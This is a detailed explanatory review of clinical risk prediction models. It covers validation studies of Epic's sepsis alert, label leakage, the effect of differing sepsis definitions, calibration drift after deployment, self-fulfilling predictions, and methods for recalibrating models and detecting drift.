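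**Was there a recommendation?** This explanation has the most support. The directive display in Utrecht did better than the assistive one, and the Pennsylvania clinicians received a suggested action for each named patient. However, ACI-TIPI worked with only a probability. A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient may not need to be told what a 3% chance of ischaemia implies, whereas an anaesthetist choosing among several drugs might need more guidance. Kappen and colleagues similarly say that probabilities alone can be useful where clinicians already think in terms of probability.

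Advice also has to reach the clinician at the right moment. Osmanodja and colleagues told the Berlin doctors during training to consider discussing the options when the score was high, but this advice did not appear on the screen, which most of the doctors seldom looked at. REVEAL-HF may have had a similar weakness. According to its registration, reproduced in Veeva's *Risk Evaluation and Its Impact on Clinical Decision Making and Outcomes*, the alert was to include links to treatment guidelines. A doctor would have had to follow the link and work out what the guideline meant for that patient. The Pennsylvania text message, by contrast, stated the task on the morning of the patient's appointment.

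None of these trials randomly assigned clinicians to see either a risk alone or the same risk with a prompt to act, so the case for recommendations still depends on comparing different hospitals, diseases and years. A trial now planned in 181 primary care practices of the UPMC health system would fill much of this gap. Its protocol, *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)*, randomises practices to three groups. Clinicians in the first will work as usual. Those in the second will see a non-interrupting flag in the record when a patient has an elevated predicted risk of overdose. Those in the third will see the same flag along with alerts that ask them to choose a course of action and justify it. If the second group does no better than the first and the third does better than both, the prompts will have caused the improvement.

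## Validation studies of sepsis alerts in use

A validation study of a risk score costs less than a trial because the hospital's record system has already calculated and stored each patient's scores. Researchers collect the scores, use the rest of the record to determine who developed sepsis and when, and discard the scores that came too late. They then measure how well the remaining scores separated patients who developed sepsis from those who did not. Such a study can show whether the scores were accurate, but not whether the alerts helped patients.

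Researchers have repeatedly validated the Epic Sepsis Model, the inpatient alarm that the company Epic supplies with its record system. Version 1 is a logistic regression that Epic developed from more than 400,000 patient encounters in three health systems. The formula adds up weighted facts about the patient, such as vital signs, laboratory results, other illnesses and drugs. The software recalculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score at which an alert appears.

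### Version 1 at Michigan

In 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, published what they described as the first independent validation of Epic's sepsis prediction model. They examined 38,455 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the model had an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents.

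Michigan set its alert threshold at a score of 6. Patients reached it in 18% of hospitalisations, yet the model missed 67% of sepsis cases. The alerts carried some information, but not much given how often they fired. A patient's chance of sepsis was about 7% overall, 12% with an alert and 5% without one.

Doctors treated many of the sepsis cases that the model missed. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, 60% of the patients the model missed still received timely antibiotics, meaning before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. These are the patients an alert might have helped, and they made up about one in 38 of the patients it flagged.

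The workload also depended on how often staff responded. If staff evaluate each flagged patient once, a PPV of 12% means evaluating about eight patients to find one with sepsis. (Healthcare Innovation gives 15 for what looks like the same strategy, which does not fit that PPV.) If staff reevaluated patients every time the score crossed 6, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would evaluate 109 patients per case. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that Michigan had paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

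### Epic's reply and the definition of sepsis

Epic told Fierce Healthcare that the researchers had not accounted for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It said a threshold of 6 suited a rapid response team that wanted to "cast a wide net", while a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses because it produces fewer false alerts.

This is a fair point about the alert burden, although 6 was within the range Epic recommended. It does not answer the other criticisms. A higher threshold would have missed more cases than the 67% missed at 6, and the AUROC does not depend on the threshold a hospital picks. Tuning could not have changed the ranking much either. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes version 1 as having static coefficients, meaning its weights were the same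 in every hospital.

Sepsis has no single conclusive test, so researchers must choose rules for deciding from the record who had it and when it began. Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan group used criteria closer to those of the federal health agencies. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, argued in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that billing varies between hospitals and that clinicians sometimes miss sepsis. He also said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, because the two sides were measuring different things.

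A separate validation cited by Dutta and colleagues supports him. It also defined sepsis by diagnosis codes, and its AUROC was 0.83, the top of Epic's range. So Epic's figure was probably reasonable for what Epic measured. But a doctor who has just ordered antibiotics for suspected sepsis gains little from a model that identifies sepsis only then.

### How clinicians' suspicion got into the score

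The model could even have learned from the orders doctors place when they suspect sepsis. Orders for blood cultures and antibiotics enter the record, and version 1 used antibiotics as an input. Patients who receive antibiotics are more likely to have sepsis, so a formula that gives them weight will look accurate even though its score partly reflects the doctor's suspicion. Researchers call this label leakage because information about the answer has leaked into the data used to predict it.

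Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. To measure the effect of timing, they took each patient's highest score before a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier. They counted orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (used to judge how severe sepsis is) as signs of treatment. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

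| Scores included | AUROC | PPV | Share of sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the first blood culture order | 0.53 | 6% | not given |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The first row includes scores from after sepsis had begun, when a prediction is no longer useful. In the last row, the PPV is about the same as the overall rate of sepsis, so staff learned nothing new from an alert. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that the team suspected some of the model's data encoded, "perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis".

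Part of the drop occurs because the record contains less information early in a stay, and not because of leakage. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria to 0.51 for those made before any sign of treatment. The AUROC of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, and the difference between the two drops is the best evidence of leakage.

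The AUROC of 0.47 may somewhat understate the Epic model's accuracy. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours, and their scores usually stopped being counted even earlier. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours, and those with no relevant orders accumulated scores until they left. That gave them more chances of a high score, which would lower the AUROC. But the comparison model had the same problem, and Epic's small advantage over it disappeared when the scores after the first order were removed.

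*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Texas. Of the 7,183 visits with an alert, 31% involved sepsis, a much higher proportion than in Michigan. But the study found a similar problem with timing. The median warning time was zero minutes, so about half of the alerts came no earlier than the sepsis itself.

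### Version 1 in other hospitals

Version 1 ranked patients much better in some hospitals than in others. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems.

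*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists the nine results. The AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 in the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 in two where 4% to 5% did. Combining these hospitals with two Michigan studies gave a pooled AUROC of 0.65 (95% interval 0.61 to 0.70), and the whole interval is below Epic's range.

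That pooled figure rests on less evidence than the total of 922,754 patients suggests. Both Michigan studies used the same health system in overlapping years, so some hospitalisations were almost certainly counted twice, and the nine hospitals all come from a single study. The wide variation between sites is more useful than the average, since no hospital could have relied on getting 0.65.

Patel and colleagues reviewed 22 studies of Epic's tools in all, and the company's figures were closer to the independent results for some tools than for others. The Deterioration Index, which predicts death or an unplanned transfer to intensive care, had a pooled AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.80 from Epic's own sites. For the End-of-Life Care Index, independent studies found 0.76 and Epic reported 0.89. For the readmission model, the figures were 0.70 and 0.73.

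An Epic spokesperson replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of the studies in the review concerned first-generation models, and that hospitals can adapt the current sepsis model to their own patients. The first point is true of the review's sepsis studies, but many hospitals still use the older model. Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations used it, while 95 had version 2.

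### Version 2 and the meaning of its score

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 encounters in four health systems just after each had adopted version 2. All four had retrained the model locally.

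To compare the systems, the researchers found the threshold in each that caught 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed. The PPVs in the table are for patients who reached that threshold.

| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory, Atlanta | MetroHealth, Cleveland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
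| Median warning before sepsis criteria | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site. Version 1 was still running in the background on the same patients, with AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs from 7% to 14%. Epic's own AUROCs for version 2, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to the independent ones. When Wong and colleagues excluded all scores recorded after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, version 2's AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Version 2 therefore seems to depend much less than version 1 on clinicians' suspicion of sepsis.

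The model did better where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department. Wong and colleagues think that sepsis acquired outside hospital is easier to predict than sepsis that develops during a complicated stay. The model cannot give reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers at Michigan excluded 30% of the sepsis cases. The threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases therefore caught about 42% of all cases. Many of the excluded patients would have been difficult to flag early anyway, since they already met the criteria within an hour.

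A score of 20 would put a patient above the 60% line at Michigan and well below it at Emory. A hospital that copied Emory's threshold of 37 could miss many of the cases it expected to catch. However, different thresholds alone do not prove that the same score means a different risk at each hospital. If sepsis is harder to predict at Michigan, even perfectly calibrated probabilities would be lower there before sepsis began.

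The PPVs are better evidence. If the scores were calibrated percentages, at least 37% of the Emory patients who reached 37 would have had sepsis, but only 25% did. Michigan's score was closest to a true percentage, since 13% of patients who reached 14 had sepsis. In Cleveland, 20% of patients who reached 35 had sepsis, while in Oregon 26% of those who reached the lower score of 29 did. A doctor who moved from Oregon to Cleveland and kept reading the score the same way would overestimate her patients' risk.

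Dutta and colleagues state that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk, but a number between 0 and 100 is easily read that way. Epic described version 1 as giving a probability of sepsis. Aquino (2019) reported on a talk by T. Scott Isbell of Saint Louis University Hospital, where alerts appeared at "six percent" in the emergency department and eight percent on the wards. In the Epic report that Isbell cited, 16% of patients above a threshold of 4 had sepsis. At Michigan the figure was only 12%, even though the threshold was higher, at 6.

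Dutta and colleagues also measured version 2's calibration at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States. They divided the scores by 100, sorted the patients into ten groups by score and compared each group's average score with its observed rate of sepsis. The average gap was five percentage points for the sepsis definition the model had been trained on. Only 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis, so a model that gave every patient a risk of zero would have had a smaller average gap, of 2.9 points. The score still ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.89, but nobody should have read it as a percentage.

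### Counting patients or counting predictions

All the PPVs so far count each patient or hospital stay once, but the software produces a new score every 15 minutes, and staff have to deal with each alert as it comes. Suppose a patient triggers alerts on Monday, Tuesday and Thursday and develops sepsis on Thursday night. This is one success if we count by patient, but one correct alert and two false ones if we count by prediction, with sepsis in the next eight hours as the event. A patient who triggers ten alerts and never develops sepsis is one false positive by the first method and ten by the second.

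*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals around Boston, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. Version 2 was running silently, so its scores could not have influenced care. The study used the threshold of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

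The patient-level analysis used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or the highest score of the whole stay for patients who never developed it. The AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one. The prediction-level analysis took the highest score of the previous two hours at each hour of the stay and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The AUROC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to about 4%, or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one.

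Tuttle and colleagues argue that the patient-level method overstates a model's performance, because researchers use their knowledge of when sepsis began to choose which scores count. This excludes false alerts from earlier in a sepsis patient's stay. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so many of them had little time to trigger a false alert.

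The fall in PPV is well supported. Across four systems, Wong and colleagues found a prediction-level PPV of 3% to 5% over a 12-hour window, and staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each true one. The fall in AUROC is less certain. Wong and colleagues found prediction-level values of 0.75 to 0.85 over the same window, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 over eight hours, both well above the 0.62 that Tuttle and colleagues found. Tuttle and colleagues used the general version of the model, without local retraining. They also averaged performance calculated separately for each hour of the stay, so their AUROC does not reflect any benefit from the model's higher scores in the first hours, when most sepsis begins.

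Hospitals often mute further alerts for some hours after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell again, to 0.53. They think early false alerts, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, silenced the alerts that would have come at the right time. Muting reduces the alert burden, as Wong and colleagues also found, but it does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

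The right count for a hospital depends on what the alert is for. If an alert puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, the patient-level PPV of 14.5% is roughly the right figure. If it asks a doctor to start treatment now, the figure is closer to 4%, and treatment would have to be worthwhile even at that low a probability of sepsis.

### The same scores under three definitions

The definition of sepsis remained a problem with version 2. Dutta and colleagues applied three definitions to 198,494 encounters from 2024, in which clinicians never saw the scores. Sepsis-3, the usual choice in research and the one used to train the model, requires suspected infection and failing organs. SEP-1 is the basis for American hospital quality reporting. The Adult Sepsis Event, a federal definition for tracking how common sepsis is, requires a longer course of antibiotics.

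| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| PPV at a threshold balancing missed cases and false alerts | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median warning | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

The patients and scores were the same in every column. SEP-1 gave the highest AUROC but a lower PPV than Sepsis-3, mainly because fewer patients met its criteria. A vendor and a critic could each choose a definition in good faith and reach quite different conclusions about the same alarm. The PPV did not exceed 50% under any of the three definitions, even at very high scores.

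Definitions of sepsis based on treatment can also misclassify alerts. In the study by Wong and colleagues, a patient counted as having sepsis only after receiving both a culture and antibiotics. If the model flagged a real case that the doctors never recognised, the alert counted as false. An alert could also wrongly count as correct if it prompted a doctor to order those tests and drugs. Wong and colleagues found no change in the rate of sepsis after version 2 arrived, which suggests that this second effect was small, but the four systems had already been using alerts from version 1, which may have had the same effect.

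The definition of sepsis can also hide leakage. Dutta and colleagues repeated the Michigan test on version 2 and concluded that its performance did not fall significantly when they kept only the scores from before treatment. But for Sepsis-3 they had dated onset to the first culture or antibiotics, so discarding the scores after those orders removed almost nothing, and the lack of a significant fall is weak evidence against leakage. When they used the first lactate order as the cut-off instead, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The small drop that Wong and colleagues found is better evidence that version 2 has largely overcome the problem.

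Measured accuracy depends as much on which patients are included as on how sepsis is defined. About two-thirds of the encounters at Mass General Brigham were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and only 0.3% of those involved sepsis. A score can fairly easily rank these patients below the ones who were ill enough to stay, which raises the overall AUROC. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75. The best-balanced threshold for this group was 18, which caught 69% of the sepsis cases and flagged 36% of all the patients.

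## Repeated validation: how calibration decays after deployment

Most validation studies report one result for the whole period they cover. If researchers instead test the unchanged formula on each new year's patients, they can see whether patients given a 20% risk still have the outcome as often as they did at the start. They can also check whether any change coincided with changes in patients, treatment or records. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that every model has an expiry date, usually unstated, and that a single validation shows how a model performs only at one place and time.

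### Kidney injury in the veterans' hospitals

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models using data from admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003. Each model predicted whether a patient would develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, while in hospital. Some were regressions, like version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model, and others were machine-learning models, including a neural network and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The researchers left the models unchanged and tested them on admissions from each of the next nine years.

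The models went on ranking patients about as well as before, with AUROCs of roughly 0.75, but their probabilities became too high as the share of patients who developed kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the period. The overestimate grew over time in the regressions but stayed small in the random forest and the neural network, whose predictions remained accurate for more of the patients.

Davis and colleagues linked the growing overestimate to the falling rate of kidney injury. The gap between the two kinds of model appeared when the relationships between risk factors and kidney injury changed. Meanwhile, patients had become older, and more of them had a history of diabetes or cancer. Those changes should have raised the rate of kidney injury, so care or record-keeping had probably changed as well.

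A thesis from the same project, Davis (2017), *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, adds models of death within 30 days of admission. Regressions again drifted more, except for one that penalised large weights, which drifted about as little as the random forest. So the advantage may come partly from how a method guards against extreme weights, and a hospital should not assume that a model is stable because it uses machine learning.

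### EuroSCORE and deaths after heart surgery

EuroSCORE estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *Dynamic trends in cardiac surgery* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2013) compared its predictions with the outcomes of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* later reported the same comparison for two older age groups.

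| Patients | Average predicted risk, start and end | Deaths in hospital, start and end |
|---|---|---|
| All adults, 2001 to 2011 | 5.6%, 7.6% | 4.1%, 2.8% |
| Aged 70 to 79, 2002 to 2016 | 7.9%, 10.6% | 5.1%, 3.0% |
| Aged 80 and over, 2002 to 2016 | 14.2%, 15.0% | 8.9%, 4.4% |

At the start of the larger study, the score predicted about 1.4 deaths for each one that occurred, and by the end it predicted 2.7. By then, a surgical unit with average patients and twice the national death rate would have had fewer deaths than EuroSCORE predicted, and might have looked excellent. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no clear decline, so monitoring it would not have revealed the worsening calibration.

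The average predicted risk rose because patients were older, more of them had recently had a heart attack, and simple bypass operations fell from 67.5% to 51.2% of the total. Hickey and colleagues suggest that surgeons took on sicker patients because anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had improved. In the oldest group, predicted risk barely changed while the death rate halved, which supports the idea that care improved. Surgeons might also have become better at selecting fitter 80-year-olds, in ways the score does not record.

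A single correction would not have fixed every patient's predicted risk, because some risk factors changed in weight more than others. *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery* (Hickey et al., 2013) let the weight of each factor vary over time. The urgency of the operation kept roughly the same weight, but poor function of the heart's main pumping chamber and surgery on the aorta in the chest came to add less risk than they did in the fixed model.

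EuroSCORE II replaced the original EuroSCORE in 2011. *Prospective validation of the EuroSCORE II risk model* tested both on 2,296 patients at a Dutch hospital, where 2.4% of them died. The median prediction was 10.7% from the old logistic version and 1.6% from the new one. The study's conclusion that the new score underestimated deaths was based on comparing a median prediction with an average death rate. A few very high predictions pull the average prediction above the median, so the true underestimate was probably smaller than it looks.

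### Two models running at Vanderbilt

Most drift studies have used stored research data. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) instead used scores that two models had produced in the live record system at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee.

Vanderbilt recalibrated LACE+, a Canadian model of readmission within 30 days, to its own patients, and tracked the ratio of observed to predicted readmissions every month from January 2018 to March 2022. The ratio showed no trend for two and a half years, then may have begun to fall in the last year. The hospital uses LACE+ to judge the quality of its care, so a falling ratio might mean either that it was preventing readmissions or that the model had become miscalibrated, and the ratio alone is not enough to tell which.

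The other model, VSAIL, predicts suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt within 30 days. In its first year, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the figure jumped to 136 because the hospital had started running the model on a much broader group of patients, in whom the event was rarer. Among the kind of patients it had originally covered, the figure was still 22. An alarm on the overall figure would have gone off, but retraining the model would have been the wrong first response.

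### Changed patients, treatment and records

A change in patients does not necessarily spoil calibration. If a ward starts admitting older people and the formula handles age correctly, its predictions will rise along with the event rate. Calibration worsens when the new patients differ in ways the formula leaves out, or when the formula was already wrong about a kind of patient who has now become common. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes two dementia models developed on younger people. Cholesterol and body weight relate to dementia differently at different ages, so in an older group the models underestimate low risks and overestimate high ones.

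Because of treatment, patients can have a lower risk than earlier patients with the same data. One model of heart and metabolic disease used data from 1989 to 2005, and researchers tested it on Australians followed from 2004 to 2012. By then more people were taking statins and blood pressure drugs, and the model overestimated the Australians' risk. The two studies also defined heart disease differently, so the change in treatment may not explain the whole error.

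The way data are collected can change while patients and treatment stay the same. A well-known prostate cancer model was developed when doctors took six tissue samples at each biopsy. Doctors later took twelve, and pathologists began to classify more tumours as high-grade, so biopsies found more cancer and the model's probabilities became too low. The meaning of an input can also change. Researchers following a protocol record almost any relative with prostate cancer, but busy clinicians tend to note only the striking cases, so a recorded family history indicates a higher risk in the clinic.

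*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in use at one large healthcare organisation. Calibration drifted in all four, often before discrimination changed. The decline was more strongly associated with missing inputs and late data than with changes in the patient population. Four systems in one organisation are too few to establish that this holds elsewhere, but the finding is a reason to check the data feed before attributing a decline to changes in the patient population.

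### When acting on a prediction prevents the event

A model can also lose calibration because it works. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, point out that the more a model and the treatment it guides improve outcomes, the faster the model will seem to deteriorate.

Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of the 100 would have the event if nobody intervened. Another 20 events occur among the 900 patients it does not flag. The PPV is 40%, and the model catches 40 of 60 events, or 67%. Now clinicians treat everyone who is flagged, and the treatment prevents half the events. Only 20 flagged patients have the event, so the PPV appears to be 20% and the model appears to catch 20 of 40 events, or 50%. Both figures fall even though the model makes the same predictions as before and has helped to prevent 20 events.

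Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, estimated by simulation how large this effect can be. When the chance of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the observed sensitivity was off by about 40% and the PPV by about 65%, in relative terms. They propose a correction that adds the prevented events back:

true PPV = observed PPV + (events prevented per patient / share of patients flagged)

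In the example, the model flagged 100 of 1,000 patients, a rate of 0.10, and using it prevented 20 events, or 0.02 per patient. The corrected PPV is 0.20 + 0.02/0.10 = 0.40, the same as the original PPV.

The number of prevented events is hard to estimate. Ansari and colleagues calculate it from the treatment's effect and the change in how many patients are treated. The estimate of the treatment's effect is sound only if treated and untreated patients have no unmeasured differences, which nobody can fully test. The method also covers only models that make one prediction per patient and influence care only through alerts, which excludes a sepsis score that updates every 15 minutes.

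A simpler solution is to hide the score for a random group of patients and measure its accuracy there. Ansari and colleagues object that this may put those patients at risk once staff rely on the score. Adding treatment to the model as an input can make the problem worse, because doctors treat the sickest patients and the model may associate treatment with high risk.

Ordinary recalibration would cause harm here. If the hospital refits the example model to the new outcomes, the model will give the flagged patients a risk of 20% instead of 40%. Clinicians who treat above 30% will stop treating them, and the events that treatment prevented will return. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* raises a similar concern about a Scottish score, because family doctors could already see version 3, and might act on it, while researchers were preparing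 version 4.

### When a prediction fulfils itself

The opposite can happen when doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor outlook. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer. The hospital uses tumour growth rate to predict six-month survival and reserves radiotherapy for those likely to live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital withholds radiotherapy from the people it would have helped.

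An invented example shows why validation can miss this. Of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of 100 with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive six months with it and 20 without. While everyone is treated, the model correctly predicts survival rates of 60% and 40%, and its AUROC is 0.60. The hospital then stops treating the patients with fast-growing tumours, and 20 more of them die. The AUROC rises to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart.

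A calibration check would catch the change, since the model predicted 40% survival for the second group and only 20% survived. But if the hospital responded by recalibrating the model, the new predictions of 20% would be correct, and the decision not to treat these patients would seem even better justified.

A change in AUROC is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how doctors treated patients before the model was deployed. Suppose the event is bad, the treatment helps, and doctors use the model to treat only high-risk patients. If they previously treated nobody, the high-risk group's event rate falls towards everyone else's, so the benefit to those patients lowers the AUROC. If they previously treated everybody, low-risk patients lose a treatment that was helping them, and the AUROC falls because their event rate rises towards that of the high-risk group.

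Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed outcomes. Before deployment, patients given a 20% risk have an event rate of 20% under the old treatment policy. If the rate is still 20% under the new policy, either their treatment did not change or the change had no effect. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions.

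That conclusion seems too strong. If a score lets doctors stop an ineffective treatment, event rates and calibration stay the same, but patients avoid the side effects. The proof also assumes that doctors previously treated everybody or nobody, and that the model uses a single yes-or-no fact. It does show that stable calibration isn't evidence that a model improves outcomes, and that losing calibration doesn't necessarily mean the model has failed.

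### Repairing the probabilities

Once a hospital decides that a model's predictions need correcting, it can start with the smallest change. *Learning from drops*, a 2026 review of liquid biopsies (tests that look for cancer in blood and other fluids), describes the usual order. The hospital first shifts all the predictions up or down, then stretches or compresses them. It re-estimates the weights of the risk factors only if that is not enough.

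The shift changes each patient's log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 20% has odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Shifting the log-odds keeps every corrected probability between 0 and 100%. A logistic regression calculates the log-odds by adding a constant, called the intercept, to the weighted facts about the patient, so changing the intercept moves every patient's log-odds by the same amount.

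Suppose a model predicts an average risk of 10%, but only 5% of patients have the event. The log-odds are ln(0.10/0.90) = −2.20 for the prediction and ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94 for the observed rate. The difference, about −0.75, is the shift. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% has log-odds of −1.39. Subtracting 0.75 gives about −2.13, which is a probability of 11%.

This patient's corrected risk is still just above a treatment threshold of 10%. Anyone with a stated risk between 10% and 19% drops below the threshold after correction, so the uncorrected model placed all of those patients above it when their risk was too low to justify treatment. The calculation is slightly approximate. If half the patients had predictions of 2% and half had 18%, the shift would lower the average to 5.2%, and software would find the slightly larger shift that gives exactly 5%.

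If the predictions are also too extreme, a shift is not enough. The next step is to multiply the log-odds by the calibration slope before adding the new intercept. A slope below 1 pulls predictions closer together, and a slope above 1 spreads them out. Suppose predictions of 10% are correct but the slope is 0.5. A patient given 50% has nine times the odds of a patient given 10%. The correction reduces that ratio to its square root, three, so the 50% becomes 25%. A prediction of 1.2% rises to about 3.6%. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model of death from COVID-19 with a pooled slope this low (0.50) across 24 groups of patients in 16 countries.

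Neither step changes the order of the patients, so neither can improve the AUROC. If the risk factors have gained or lost importance, as they did in heart surgery, the hospital has to refit the model by estimating some or all of the weights again. Refitting can also improve the ranking, as it did for the Utrecht nausea model. *Real world deployment of a pancreatic cancer risk model* (2026) refitted a model on patients from 2018 and 2019 and tested it on patients from 2020. With one method of filling in missing data, the 1% of people with the highest scores included 46 of 253 cancers before refitting and 60 afterwards.

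Refitting needs more data because it estimates many numbers instead of one or two. With too few patients, the new weights fit noise. Binuya and colleagues found broad agreement that researchers should update a reasonable existing model rather than start again, since a new model discards information from earlier studies. According to *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, no single updating method has proved best in comparisons, and the best choice depends on factors such as the number of patients and the event rate.

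*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (2026) used a simulation to test how often to retrain a model that predicts which children will need a hospital bed. Without updates, the model's AUROC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, and its average daily error in the number of beds rose from 2.7 to 10.6. After 2022 it increasingly underestimated admissions among high-risk children, so drift does not always make predictions too high. Weekly retraining reduced the 2024 error to 1.8 beds, but over the whole simulation, retraining every fortnight or every month did nearly as well.

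The other simulation, *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026), trained a model on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 and ran it on the next six years. The unchanged model's average AUROC was 0.875, slightly higher than in training, but its average daily bed error rose from almost zero to 7.4. Part of that rise is artificial, because a model's average prediction usually matches the average outcome in its training data. Retraining every six months raised the AUROC to 0.893, and retraining every three months raised it to 0.892. Both studies predicted admission, which a hospital can confirm within hours or days, whereas a model that predicts death within a year can't be retrained weekly on last week's results.

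### Detecting drift

Updating models on a fixed schedule will change some needlessly and leave others miscalibrated for months. Davis's *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments* presents an alternative with three parts. The first is a calibration curve that updates as each patient's outcome arrives. The second is a detector that monitors the curve, signals when calibration has worsened, and indicates which recent patients' data to use to update the model. The third is a statistical test that compares the available updates and recommends a simple one if it performs as well as the more complex ones.

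Repeated validation depends on observed outcomes. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation needs at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller of two groups, those who had the event and those who didn't. If 5% of patients have the event, a unit needs about 2,000 patients to observe 100 events. At 500 patients a year, that would take four years, and calibration might have changed again by then. Davis, Walsh and Matheny suggest that small hospitals could pool their data through regional health information exchanges.

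Outcome data can also be late or wrong. Staff may not enter a diagnosis until weeks after discharge, and the hospital may never learn that a patient was readmitted somewhere else. Missing inputs and data delays can be detected without waiting for outcomes, and in Kopanitsa's four systems they gave early signs of trouble, while outcome-based monitoring lagged. These signals can show that something in the data has changed, but they can't show whether about 20% of patients given a 20% risk still have the predicted outcome.

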